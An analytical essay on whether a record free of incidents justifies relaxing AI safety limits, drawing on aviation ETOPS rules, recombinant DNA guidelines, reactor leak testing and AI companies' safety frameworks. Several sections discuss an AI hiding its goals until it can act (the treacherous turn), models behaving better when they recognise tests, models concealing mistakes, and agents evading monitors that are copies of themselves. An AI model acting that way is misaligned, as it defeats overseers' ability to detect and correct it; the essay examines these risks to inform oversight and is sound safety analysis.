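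A rule that rewards clean records could encourage companies to record fewer of their incidents. Finke expects companies with a financial stake in AI development to put substantial effort into satisfying any condition for relaxing limits, whatever its purpose. If the condition is a year without reported incidents, the easiest way to meet it may be to stop looking for them. If a company goes from recording 80% of its incidents to 20% while the true number stays the same, it will appear to have cut them by three quarters.

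Outsiders with access to the logs can check for under-reporting. Suppose two teams search the same logs separately. One finds 20 incidents, the other finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's incidents, so it probably found about half of all incidents, which suggests a total of about 30. Together the teams found 25, so they probably missed about five. This method underestimates the total if both teams tend to miss the same kind of incident, but it is far better than trusting a report of no incidents. Most under-reporting is a problem of access and incentives, so it is easier to fix than the problem of changing models.

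### An AI that waits

Better reporting doesn't help if a dangerous system deliberately gives people nothing to report. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an AI whose goals conflict with those of its makers. If it is clever enough, it will realize that misbehaving while it is weak would get it shut down or altered, so it cooperates until it is too strong to stop and then acts on its real goals. Bostrom calls this a *treacherous turn*.

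He also tells a story about how people might come to be unprepared for a treacherous turn. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a military drone fires on civilians. Some people call for tighter control. Others say that smarter machines would make fewer mistakes, and they turn out to be right. Accident rates fall for years, and the people who gave warnings look increasingly foolish. By the time somebody builds an AI capable of a treacherous turn, everyone has learned that smarter means safer, and the AI's good behavior in tests seems to confirm it.

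The accident figures in this story are accurate, but they measure how often machines make mistakes, and the final danger comes from a machine that makes very few. If that machine would behave perfectly until it could succeed, it is as likely as a safe machine to produce a clean record. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, however long the record is.

The same thing can happen without deception when one hidden cause determines the result of every test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) studies this problem for a nuclear reactor's protection system. An assessor may doubt the tests' independence at least as much as the system's safety. By the paper's formula, if she starts out 90% sure that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, no number of clean tests will make her more than 90.001% sure.

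Since 2025, developers and outside testers have repeatedly seen models recognize that they were being tested, and sometimes note it in their written reasoning. This weakens an otherwise good way to build a record quickly, which is to make tests harder than real use. Salako and colleagues explain that success in such tests is a cautious guide to success outside them. But the argument assumes that the system handles each kind of situation the same way in tests and in real use, which isn't true of a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test. Recognizing a test is not the same as deceiving the testers, since a model might behave just as it would have anyway, but testers can't assume that it will.

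How much a clean record tells us depends on how well a dangerous model could hide, which the record can't settle by itself. If concealment is difficult, a dangerous model would make slips, so a closely watched record would be strong evidence of safety and an unwatched one very weak evidence. Suppose a model with hidden goals gives itself away once in 100,000 sessions, and monitors notice one slip in ten. The chance of finding nothing in three million monitored sessions is then about 5%, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of about 20 in favor of the model having no hidden goals. But if the model gives itself away only once in 100 billion sessions, the same result provides almost no evidence.

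Developers can also test how well a model conceals things when told to. If it does this badly, its clean record should count for more. A model could deliberately do badly on the test, but only if it were already fairly good at concealment. Models have also improved in steps, so there may be a generation that tries to deceive people but isn't yet good at it. Developers would then see failed attempts before successful ones, unless the improvement came too suddenly. They could also destroy this evidence by training a model until the signs of deception disappear, because that might remove the deception or only the signs. Keeping some monitoring results out of training would help preserve the evidence.

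Even a few traces should matter a lot. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes a rule in which confidence rises slowly while a system stays within its safety indicators and drops at once if the system violates one. By that standard, AI developers don't have a record free of traces, because some of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in September involved models that had concealed their mistakes, although this falls well short of planning a treacherous turn.

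The possibility of a treacherous turn doesn't make a clean record worse evidence about ordinary accidents. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that severe harm doesn't require stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and nobody had hidden anything. A long clean record is still good evidence that an AI system rarely makes such blunders. But it becomes weaker evidence about deliberate deception as models become more capable, so it is weakest for the models people worry about most.

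### When nobody would be left to notice

A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no one to record it, so people will always find that it has never happened. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes the past look safer than it was.

Suppose each of 1,000 planets like Earth has a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption, and its people have a 10% chance of surviving one. About 500 planets have the eruption, and people survive on 50 of them. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, and 50 of them, or 9%, have had an eruption. People who used their planets' histories to estimate the chance of an eruption would put it at 9% instead of 50%. The error is larger for deadlier events.

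Ćirković and colleagues wrote mainly about natural dangers such as asteroids, for which scientists rely heavily on evidence from Earth's own past. They say other kinds of evidence can avoid the bias. For example, astronomers can study the stars near the Sun instead of inferring from Earth's survival that stars rarely pass close by.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that some histories are unobservable but denies that this biases estimates based on the past. Posts on the online forum LessWrong had rejected this supposed bias, the "anthropic shadow", a year earlier. In one of their examples, the Cold War has a 99% chance of ending in extinction in some worlds and a 10% chance in others. Out of 1,000 worlds of each kind, people survive in ten of the first and 900 of the second. Survivors who began at even odds should therefore think it 90 times as likely that they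 live in the safer kind of world. Two leading theories of how to reason about one's own existence, which often disagree, both give this answer.

Another argument is about consistency. Suppose you are forced to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun that is equally likely to hold one bullet or five, spinning the cylinder before each turn. Before you start, you can work out that surviving two turns would make one bullet 25 times as likely as five. It would be strange to survive both and then reject that conclusion because you couldn't have observed your own death.

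The dispute is over whether to treat our survival as evidence or as a given. The table compares a world where the catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening in some period with one where the chance is 1%, and gives the likelihood ratio in favor of the safer world after a period without a catastrophe.

| Chance that humanity survives the catastrophe | Ratio if survival counts as evidence | Ratio if we take survival for granted |
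|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 90% | 1.98 | 1.88 |
| 10% | 1.98 | 1.10 |
| 0% | 1.98 | 1.00 |

The critics seem to be right, because people who take their survival for granted ignore the evidence it provides. A version of the anthropic shadow may still apply if the universe contains a great many inhabited planets, but this depends on which observers you think you could have been, and philosophers don't agree on how to decide that.

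The anthropic shadow is the weakest of these objections. The dispute over it makes no difference for lesser catastrophes, as the top row shows, because if an AI disaster killed a million people, billions would be left to record it. A technology dangerous enough to cause extinction would probably cause some lesser disasters first, so their absence is evidence about extinction risk that the shadow can't hide. Even for extinction, the dispute matters little for AI because the record is so short. Five clean years have a likelihood ratio of only 1.05 against a 1% yearly risk, so the shadow could at most reduce that ratio to 1.

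### What a billion users can show

More than a billion people now use AI, which an optimist can fairly call an enormous amount of exposure. If each used it once a day, there would be 365 billion uses a year. After one year without a catastrophe, the zero-failure bound would be about one in 120 billion per use.

A clean record is strong evidence against some predictions. Suppose someone claims that today's models, with today's safeguards, give any determined amateur a 1% chance each year of killing thousands of people. If there are a billion users and one in a million wants to do this, that is 1,000 people, and we should expect about ten attacks a year. The chance of a year with none would be about one in 22,000. So either the claim about the models is badly wrong or far fewer people are trying. Both are good news, and the objections above don't weaken this conclusion much. The claim and the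 record both concern models with safeguards, and an attack of this kind needs no new ability, would be hard to miss and would leave plenty of survivors.

The same record shows very little if each of the 1,000 people has a one-in-100,000 chance of success each year. We would expect one attack in a hundred years, so nearly every year would be clean. The low upper bound on risk per use doesn't help either, because it still allows about three catastrophes a year.

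Most of the billion people also use AI for ordinary tasks, and much of their use involved models weaker than today's best. A model released last month has had only a month of use, however many people used its predecessors. The predecessors' record is still some evidence about the developers, who have replaced their models many times without a catastrophe, and the strict rule in IEC 61508 would wrongly ignore it. But each replacement is only one trial, and ten generations without a catastrophe leave a zero-failure bound of 26% for the next one. The true risk is probably far lower, but the evidence for that has to come mostly from tests of the new model.

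## Limits that were relaxed on purpose: twin-engine flights, recombinant DNA and reactor leak tests

Regulators have sometimes relaxed a safety rule openly, on evidence they had asked for. US officials did this when they let twin-engine airliners fly farther from airports, eased the precautions for recombinant DNA experiments, and let nuclear plants test their reactor buildings for leaks less often. Because all three decisions seem to have turned out well, they can show how to loosen a rule carefully but not how often loosening ends well. The easing of bank rules before 2008 is a reminder that loosening may end badly.

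### How far a twin-engine airliner may fly from an airport

An airliner with two engines can keep flying if one fails, but its crew must then land at the nearest suitable airport. The longer this takes, the greater the chance that the other engine fails too. In 1953 US regulators required airliners with two or three engines to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, calculated at their speed with one engine out. They exempted three-engine aircraft in 1964, according to the FAA's guide for airlines, *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008).

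By the 1980s engines had become much more reliable, and airlines wanted to fly twin-engine jets directly across the Atlantic. The FAA relaxed the limit in steps under a program called ETOPS.

| Year | Farthest allowed from an airport | Engine shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Experience the airline needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 60 minutes | no set rate | none |
| 1977 | 75 minutes, in the Caribbean | no set rate | none |
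| 1985 | 120 minutes | no set rate at first, about 0.05 from 1988 | 12 months with the same aircraft and engines |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | 0.02 | 12 months of flights at 120 minutes |
| 2000 | 207 minutes, in the North Pacific | 0.02 | approval for 180 minutes |
| 2007 | 240 minutes or more, on certain remote routes | 0.01 | approval for 180 minutes; to go beyond 240, 24 months at 180 or more, including 12 at 240 |

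The shutdown rate covers every aircraft of the same type in the world. The FAA normally wanted at least 250,000 engine-hours of service before it judged a type. A type with a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours would have about five shutdowns over that period. This was enough for the FAA to tell a good engine from a mediocre one, because a type with a true rate of 0.05 would have five or fewer shutdowns only about 1.5% of the time.

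The FAA also looked at why each engine had stopped. Until the end of 1988 it had no target rate and required manufacturers to correct every problem that had come up in service. Even after that, a type with a rate of about 0.05 could get approval for 120 minutes only if the manufacturer showed that its planned corrections would bring the rate down to 0.02.

### Counting engine failures instead of crashes

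At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, an engine has a one-in-50,000 chance of stopping in any given hour. An eight-hour flight with two engines has 16 engine-hours, so the chance of one shutdown is 3.2 in 10,000. If the crew then needs three hours to reach an airport, the other engine has a 6 in 100,000 chance of stopping on the way. If the two failures are independent, multiplying these chances gives about 2 in 100 million flights that lose both engines. The true figure should be lower, because few flights are three hours from an airport the whole way.

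Nobody could have supported this figure by waiting for crashes, because the zero-failure bound requires about 150 million flights without a double failure. FAA (2007), the rule that put ETOPS into regulation, reports fewer than 1,000 such flights a month worldwide in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004. At the 1985 rate, 150 million flights would take over 12,000 years, and at the 2004 rate about 400. By contrast, 34 twin-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day log about 250,000 engine-hours in a year.

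Airlines could collect those engine-hours on ordinary flights close to airports, while still obeying the 60-minute rule, because an engine runs much the same over land as over the ocean. The rule made an engine failure less dangerous but no less likely, so the failure rate recorded under it was still good evidence for relaxing it. This avoids the usual difficulty with a record built up under a safeguard, which is that the safeguard itself may explain the good results.

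The FAA cited the safety record of the 120-minute flights when it moved to 180 minutes in 1988. That record was useful for finding unexpected problems with long flights, but it could add almost nothing to the estimate for double failures. Even 100,000 flights without a double failure would have ruled out only rates above 3 per 100,000 flights, more than 1,000 times the calculated rate.

The calculation also shows how much a better engine is worth. A crash requires two failures, so halving the shutdown rate cuts the risk to a quarter. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), the proposal that led to the 2007 rule, turns this into an index:

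*L* × *D* × *E*²

where *L* is the length of the route, *D* the average distance to an airport and *E* the shutdown rate. A 5,500-mile route with an average distance of 800 miles and a rate of 0.02 scores 1,760. With a rate of 0.01, the average distance could be 3,200 miles for the same score. (The miles are nautical.)

The FAA aimed to let twin-engine aircraft use the same routes as larger ones "with no substantial change in the overall risk". It kept the risk limit about where it was, lowered its risk estimate because the engines had improved, and relaxed a safeguard by a corresponding amount. SKYbrary's *Extended Range Operations*, an aviation safety reference, reports that international guidance uses the same figure of 0.01 for flights beyond 180 minutes.

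### When one cause stops both engines

The figures above assume that the engines fail independently. Suppose instead that one shutdown in 100 has a cause that also stops the other engine. Then about 3 in a million flights would lose both engines, roughly 170 times as many as before. Shared causes would add more risk than independent failures unless they caused fewer than about one in 17,000 shutdowns. Shutdown counts can't establish that the share is this low, because 1,000 eight-hour flights a day at a rate of 0.02 would produce only about 120 shutdowns a year, and it would take 140 years to collect 17,000.

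In its 2003 proposal, the FAA said the biggest threat to long flights was losing several engines to a shared cause, a chain of failures or a lack of fuel. It had several incidents to draw on. An Eastern Airlines L-1011 nearly lost all three engines after mechanics installed the same part incorrectly in each one. Volcanic ash over Alaska severely damaged all four engines of a Boeing 747. An Air Canada 767 and an Air Transat A330 each ran out of fuel and glided to a runway. The FAA later wrote that "we were extremely lucky" that both landed safely.

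A lower rate of independent failures would have made little difference to any of these flights. The FAA dealt with shared causes one at a time as it learned of them. For example, it said that one mechanic should not work on both engines before the same flight, and it required engines to withstand heavy rain and hail. This approach works only for causes that somebody has thought of or already encountered. The figure of 2 in 100 million is good evidence that two engines will almost never fail by coincidence, but it is not an estimate of how often an airliner will lose both engines from any cause.

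### What airlines gave in return, and how they could lose permission

The aircraft needed at least three independent electrical generators. Its cargo hold needed a fire suppression system that would last for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes. Airlines had to check the weather at diversion airports and carry enough fuel to reach one even after the cabin lost pressure. For flights beyond 180 minutes, the 2007 rule added satellite telephones, because long-range radio can fail during solar flares.

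The exchange seems to have made engines safer. The FAA says that before 1985 it considered a shutdown rate of 0.02 the best the industry could achieve, and that by 2007 rates were at 0.01 or lower. It attributes much of the improvement to design changes and maintenance programs that manufacturers introduced to stay under the ETOPS maximum. Engines might have improved anyway, but manufacturers had a strong reason to investigate every shutdown because valuable routes depended on the rate.

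The FAA could also reverse its decision. It tracks the shutdown rate over the latest 12 months. If a type's worldwide rate rises above the target, the FAA asks the manufacturers how they will reduce it and can withdraw the type's approval.

When an airline's engine shutdown rate is high, the FAA requires it to investigate. The FAA shortens or revokes the airline's permission if the shutdowns have a common cause or reflect a wider problem in how the airline runs its program. A single shutdown can also lead to corrective action if its cause is worrying enough. A high rate alone does not lead to revocation. An airline with ten twin-engine aircraft might log 73,000 engine-hours a year, so a single shutdown puts its rate at 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours. Even if its engines met the 0.01 standard exactly, it would have about a 52% chance of at least one shutdown in a year. Automatic revocation would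 therefore penalize about half of such airlines every year for shutdowns that happened by chance.

The months of experience in the table were never a strict requirement. For the Boeing 777, the FAA accepted extra ground and flight tests in place of a service record. Boeing had to show that the 777 did not have the design flaws of earlier aircraft, and to report and fix problems during its early service. The FAA also let airlines replace their own months of experience with simulated or demonstration flights. According to its 2008 guide, most later approvals for airlines followed this quicker route rather than relying on years of incident-free flying.

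The FAA rule that allowed longer flights by twin-engine aircraft also tightened requirements for passenger aircraft with three or four engines when they fly more than 180 minutes from an airport. Operators of these aircraft objected that 35 years of experience had shown such requirements to be unnecessary. The FAA replied that conditions had changed, because more flights were crossing the Arctic and the US military had abandoned remote airfields that crews had relied on for diversions.

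Boeing had also studied a modern four-engine aircraft with normal fuel reserves on a 16-hour flight. If the cabin lost pressure between about 7 and 12 hours after takeoff, the crew would have to descend to an altitude where the aircraft burns more fuel, and could reach neither the destination nor the starting point. This problem had not shown up in thirty-five good years because it would matter only if the cabin lost pressure during that part of a flight, on a route without a usable airport.

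### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one species and insert it into the cells of another, usually bacteria. Some worried that they might accidentally turn a harmless bacterium into one that spread disease. In 1974 a group of prominent scientists asked their colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines that set strict limits, even though nobody had been harmed.

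The NIH banned some experiments and assigned each of the others to one of four levels of physical containment. The lowest level, P1, was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. At the highest, P4, scientists worked through gloves built into airtight cabinets. Many experiments also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

The NIH had provided no procedure for revising the guidelines. Donald Fredrickson, its director at the time, recalls that within six months they clearly needed revision, but the revision took two and a half years. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he says the molecular biologists who wrote them had especially lacked advice from experts on infection, who could have told them how unlikely it was that *E. coli* K-12, the bacterium used in most of the experiments, would ever cause an epidemic.

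The NIH then eased the guidelines in several steps:

- In December 1978 it lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted those it considered least dangerous.
- In January 1980 it lowered containment for many experiments with K-12, which about 80% of all studies used. Many scientists now had to notify only a local safety committee.
- In November 1980 it lowered containment for experiments with other hosts.
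- In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 from the guidelines.
- In April 1982 it simplified what remained, but kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions that received its money. Two well-known biologists had wanted to make them voluntary.

The dates from 1980 onward come from Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress.

### Did the NIH rely on the lack of accidents?

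Scientists did cite the accident-free record. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, writes that after ten years and millions of altered bacterial clones in thousands of laboratories, "no actual hazard has been demonstrated". But he wrote this in 1983, after most of the limits had been relaxed. At the time of the first revision, supporters could point to only a few hundred studies. If each study counts as one trial, 300 without an accident give a zero-failure bound of 1% on the chance of an accident per study, which is far too high for research that might start an epidemic.

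The early record was also weak evidence because it came from work done under strict containment, and because doctors might have failed to connect an unusual illness with a laboratory.

The first easing rested mainly on what biologists knew about E. coli K-12. In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. It had lived in laboratories for decades and survived poorly in the human gut. To cause an epidemic it would have to acquire several abilities at once, and an experiment usually added one gene or less. This argument was about why an accident would not happen, so it would have been as strong on the first day of research as after ten years without an incident.

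NIH scientists then tested the fear directly. They inserted DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and can give rodents tumors, into K-12 bacteria. They gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection, and the mice did not become infected. A lawsuit had tried to block this research, but the court ruled for the government in March 1978.

A negative result like this is weak evidence unless the experiment could have produced a positive one. In a companion study, *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) gave animals the viral DNA without any bacteria. Injected DNA infected mice, although it was 10,000 to 100,000 times less effective than the whole virus. Mice that ate at least 1,000 times the typical infectious dose for an injection stayed healthy. The injections showed that the DNA could cause an infection and that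 the scientists could detect one.

The results did not reassure everyone, because some other preparations of the combined DNA had infected mice when injected. Critics on the NIH's advisory committee added that weakened bacteria had survived in people longer than expected, and that nobody had tested whether they passed DNA to the most common gut bacteria. A divided committee voted in September 1979 to exempt most work with K-12 from the guidelines. Fredrickson chose a more cautious policy, which kept the work under the guidelines but allowed it in P1 laboratories. He had also banned scientists in those laboratories from sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth. That simple precaution probably did more to stop people from swallowing bacteria than moving from P1 to P2 would have done.

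The polyoma results appeared in 1979, so they could have had little influence on the first easing, but they were available for the much larger one in January 1980. Talbot says support for the changes came "in part" from such experiments. The NIH seems to have relied at first on knowledge of the bacterium and later on direct tests as well, with the lack of accidents as confirmation.

The NIH lowered its containment requirements and, in return, opened its decisions to more people. The advisory committee originally had 14 members, all scientists. The NIH enlarged it to 25, with at least six from fields such as law, ethics and public health. Each local safety committee needed two members from outside the institution. Anyone could propose a change, and the NIH had to publish the proposal at least 30 days before the committee met.

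The NIH could have used the same procedure to tighten the guidelines again, but it named no finding that would trigger this. It did limit the easing. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics*, Congress's technology advisers concluded that the early fears were largely unfounded but that work on dangerous organisms still needed strict controls. The K-12 exemption later gained conditions, which are listed in NIH's *Appendix C. Exemptions*. For example, the bacteria must not contain the kind of DNA loop that lets them pass genes to other bacteria. Such gene transfer would undermine the reasons for thinking them safe.

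### Reactor leak tests

A nuclear reactor stands inside a containment building, which is supposed to hold in radioactive gas if the core melts. From 1973, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule known as Appendix J required plants to test these buildings for leaks. About three times every ten years, the operator pumped air into the whole building and measured how much escaped. The operator also tested individual seals and valves, generally at least every two years.

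In 1995 the NRC added Option B, which lets plants with good results run leak tests less often. After two successful tests in a row, an operator can wait ten years before testing the whole building again. It can wait up to ten years for most seals and up to five for valves. If a seal or valve fails its test, its interval goes back to 30 months until it passes again. If the whole building fails, the operator must repeat the test within four years. The NRC did not change how much leakage it allows.

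The NRC's risk study for the change, NUREG-1493, examined about 180 tests of whole buildings. Only five had found excessive leaks that the cheaper tests of seals and valves would have missed, and those leaks barely exceeded the limit. The study concluded that even cutting whole-building tests to one every 20 years would cause an "imperceptible" increase in risk.

A rough calculation shows why. Five in 180 is about 2.8%. If a leak is equally likely to start at any time between tests, it lasts on average for half the interval, so under the old schedule a building had such a leak about 1.4% of the time. With tests three times as far apart, this rises to about 4.2%. If the chance of a core melting is one in 10,000 a year, the chance of a melted core in a leaking building rises from 1.4 to 4.2 in a million a year. But the leaks are small, and most of the danger to the public comes from accidents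 that break open the containment or bypass it.

The NRC knowingly accepted slightly more risk, because the tests were expensive and found so little. Testing only every ten years also made it harder to notice if the NRC was wrong, since a new leak could go undetected until the next test. But with about 100 reactors in the country, the NRC would still see roughly ten whole-building tests a year, enough to notice if the buildings in general were getting worse. It has since let plants extend the interval to 15 years.

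### How much of this AI has

In all three cases, the regulator relied mainly on evidence other than the absence of a catastrophe. Engineers counted engine shutdowns and leaks, and biologists tried to cause the infection they feared. AI developers can likewise count agents' attempts at unauthorized actions, which are far more common than catastrophes, and test models for dangerous behavior on isolated computers.

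They lack a well-supported way to estimate the rate of the rare event from the rate of the frequent one. Suppose an agent tries to get around its controls in one run out of 10,000, and an AI monitor misses 1% of bad behavior. Multiplying gives one undetected attempt in a million runs. But if the agent and the monitor are copies of the same model, whatever leads the agent to misbehave may also lead the monitor to overlook it, and the real figure could be close to one in 10,000. Like two engines serviced by the same careless mechanic, two copies of a model may not fail independently. Using a different developer's model as the monitor should help, although the two models may have learned from much of the same data.

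The regulators were also dealing with things that changed slowly. An engine type stays in service for decades, and K-12 was the same bacterium in 1980 as in 1976, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months. The Boeing 777 did not need a long service record, but its manufacturer knew what had gone wrong with earlier aircraft and could show that the new one did not have the same faults. An AI developer can do this only for failures it has found and understood. Biologists could also explain why K-12 was harmless, and AI developers still have no equally good explanation of why a capable model would be.

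Relaxing a limit on AI can be reversed in some cases but not in others. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restore a safeguard within hours, faster than the FAA could change an airline's routes. But once the developer has published a model for anyone to download, it cannot take the copies back.

The three regulators could also refuse to relax a limit. Airlines could not extend their own flights, and plant operators could not choose their own test intervals. The NIH is the closest parallel to an AI company because it promoted the research it regulated. It responded to concern about this dual role by bringing outsiders onto its committees and publishing its reasons.

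## How AI safety rules are loosened now

AI developers wrote most of the rules on their most capable models, so they largely decide when to loosen them. They have done so several times since 2023. The most consequential reason that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave for the changes discussed here is that a rival might be less careful. None of the three justified these changes by citing a lack of past incidents.

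### What the companies can change

Until this year Anthropic had a fixed limit, at least on paper. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". The first version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. (GovAI is a research organization that studies AI policy.)

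Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, if AI could automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for trouble. It recommends that the industry do much more, including making a strong argument that not even a state-backed team or a malicious employee has become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

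Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. The company has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log. It doesn't have to meet any particular standard of evidence to change the policy.

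Anthropic can also drop an individual safeguard without changing the policy. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the danger from its models and describes the safeguards in place. If its safeguards later depart from that description, it has to report noteworthy changes, and it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk.

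OpenAI's senior leaders make the final decision about safeguards under its Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version lets them lower safeguards in response to a rival. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising that version, so it may not last. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers containment during research, monitoring of internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

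OpenAI also wants developers to write structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that such safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each level of AI capability brings new complexity.

Google DeepMind's framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. When a model reaches a relevant level, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. Two changes have made the framework stricter. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. In April 2026, the company added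 "tracked capability levels" to spot less extreme risks sooner.

### The reasons they have given

Anthropic's loosening is the best documented, partly because the company publishes a detailed log. The table lists the main ways it loosened its rules before rewriting them this year.

| Date | What Anthropic relaxed | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests for dangerous abilities every six months instead of every three | The shorter interval led to rushed tests |
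| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and adapt on its own leads to more testing, but no longer automatically to stronger safeguards | Those abilities, at the level first considered, would not need the stronger safeguards |
| October 2024 | The basic security standard no longer covers attempts to imitate a model by training another on its output | Models under that standard had not reached potentially harmful levels |
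| May 2025 | The next security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Theft by insiders adds little to the risks the standard addresses |

The third change comes closest to being justified by test results, because Anthropic uses tests to judge whether a model has reached a harmful level. None of the four changes was justified by an improved safeguard.

The longer interval between tests could have improved safety. Anthropic said that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that the extra time had made the tests better. Suppose a rushed test catches a dangerous new ability half of the time and a careful test catches it nine times out of ten. The company would take about 4.5 months on average to notice the ability with rushed tests every three months, and about 3.7 months with careful tests every six months. But if the rushed tests caught more than about 58% of such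 abilities, the longer interval would lengthen the delay. Whether the longer interval helps therefore depends on how much better the careful tests are, which a developer could measure by running both kinds on the same model.

Anthropic based its argument about insiders on how the harm would happen. The standard was mainly meant to stop large numbers of people from getting help with weapons from an unguarded model. Anthropic thought these people were more likely to get that help through a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's filters, than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. Biologists used the same kind of reasoning about *E. coli* K-12, although nobody tested Anthropic's argument the way biologists tested the bacterium. Anthropic made the change eight days before it first applied the standard to a model, so Barkett and colleagues would want to know whether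 new safety information or the coming release had prompted it.

A clean record is missing from these reasons, which isn't surprising because the frameworks mostly tie safeguards to what a model can do. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon can still do so after ten years without an incident. Test results have also led to tighter safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company's model Astra could discover and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical", and the rating required the company to strengthen its safeguards.

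### Redefining a threshold

A company can also loosen its rules by changing what counts as crossing a threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds is for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The company considers it met if, among other things, AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. If models normally became nine times better in a year, by a combined measure of computing power and efficiency, doubling the rate would make them 81 times better in the same time.

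In July Anthropic narrowed the definition of the threshold so that it is met only if overall progress speeds up. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI's help keeps it at the old pace, the threshold is not met, even though progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration. The distinction is sensible, but it is not evidence that anything has become safer.

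METR, an organization that tests AI models, reviewed the company's August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July 15, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because a threshold marks an ability that calls for more care, while a risk estimate also accounts for the safeguards.

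On November 10, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the decision reflected "what we expect from future models", not what it had observed in current ones. The narrower definition may have delayed the declaration, but the company still made it four months later.

### When a rival is less careful

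*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety frameworks that 13 organizations had published by October 2025. At least six of the frameworks let a company consider its competitors' models when deciding which safeguards it needs.

Clauses that let a developer loosen its safeguards in response to a rival have changed since 2023. That year, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. A year later, its policy required only that another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI had no such clause in 2023 but added one in April 2025. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards,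 OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards. It must publicly acknowledge the reduction, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that whether it adopted safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It deleted that line in September, but could still adjust its security if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Meta counted a model as critical only if a disaster could not happen without "this particular model". Read literally, this test would exempt the second company to build a dangerous model, because the first company's model would already make the disaster possible. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

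The argument for such clauses is strongest for deliberate misuse. Suppose 100 people want an AI's help in building a weapon, and a rival's model will help anyone who asks. If all 100 can switch to the rival's model, the careful company's filters stop nobody. If 30 of them can't access it, or need help with something it does badly, the filters still stop those 30. Some may also want to combine two models with different strengths, and then removing the careful company's filters would make the rival's model more dangerous too.

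The argument mostly fails for accidents. If a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the number of people it harms grows with the number who use it, regardless of what a rival's model does. Likewise, each model that might pursue goals its developer never intended adds another chance of disaster.

Before lowering its safeguards, a company also has to judge how capable the rival's model is, whether the rival's safeguards really are weaker, and whether total risk would stay about the same. Williams and colleagues explain why each judgment is difficult. In 2025 Anthropic could not say definitively whether its own model, Claude Opus 4, had passed a threshold, and companies keep some safeguards secret. If a company is right about each question 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will be right about all three only about half the time.

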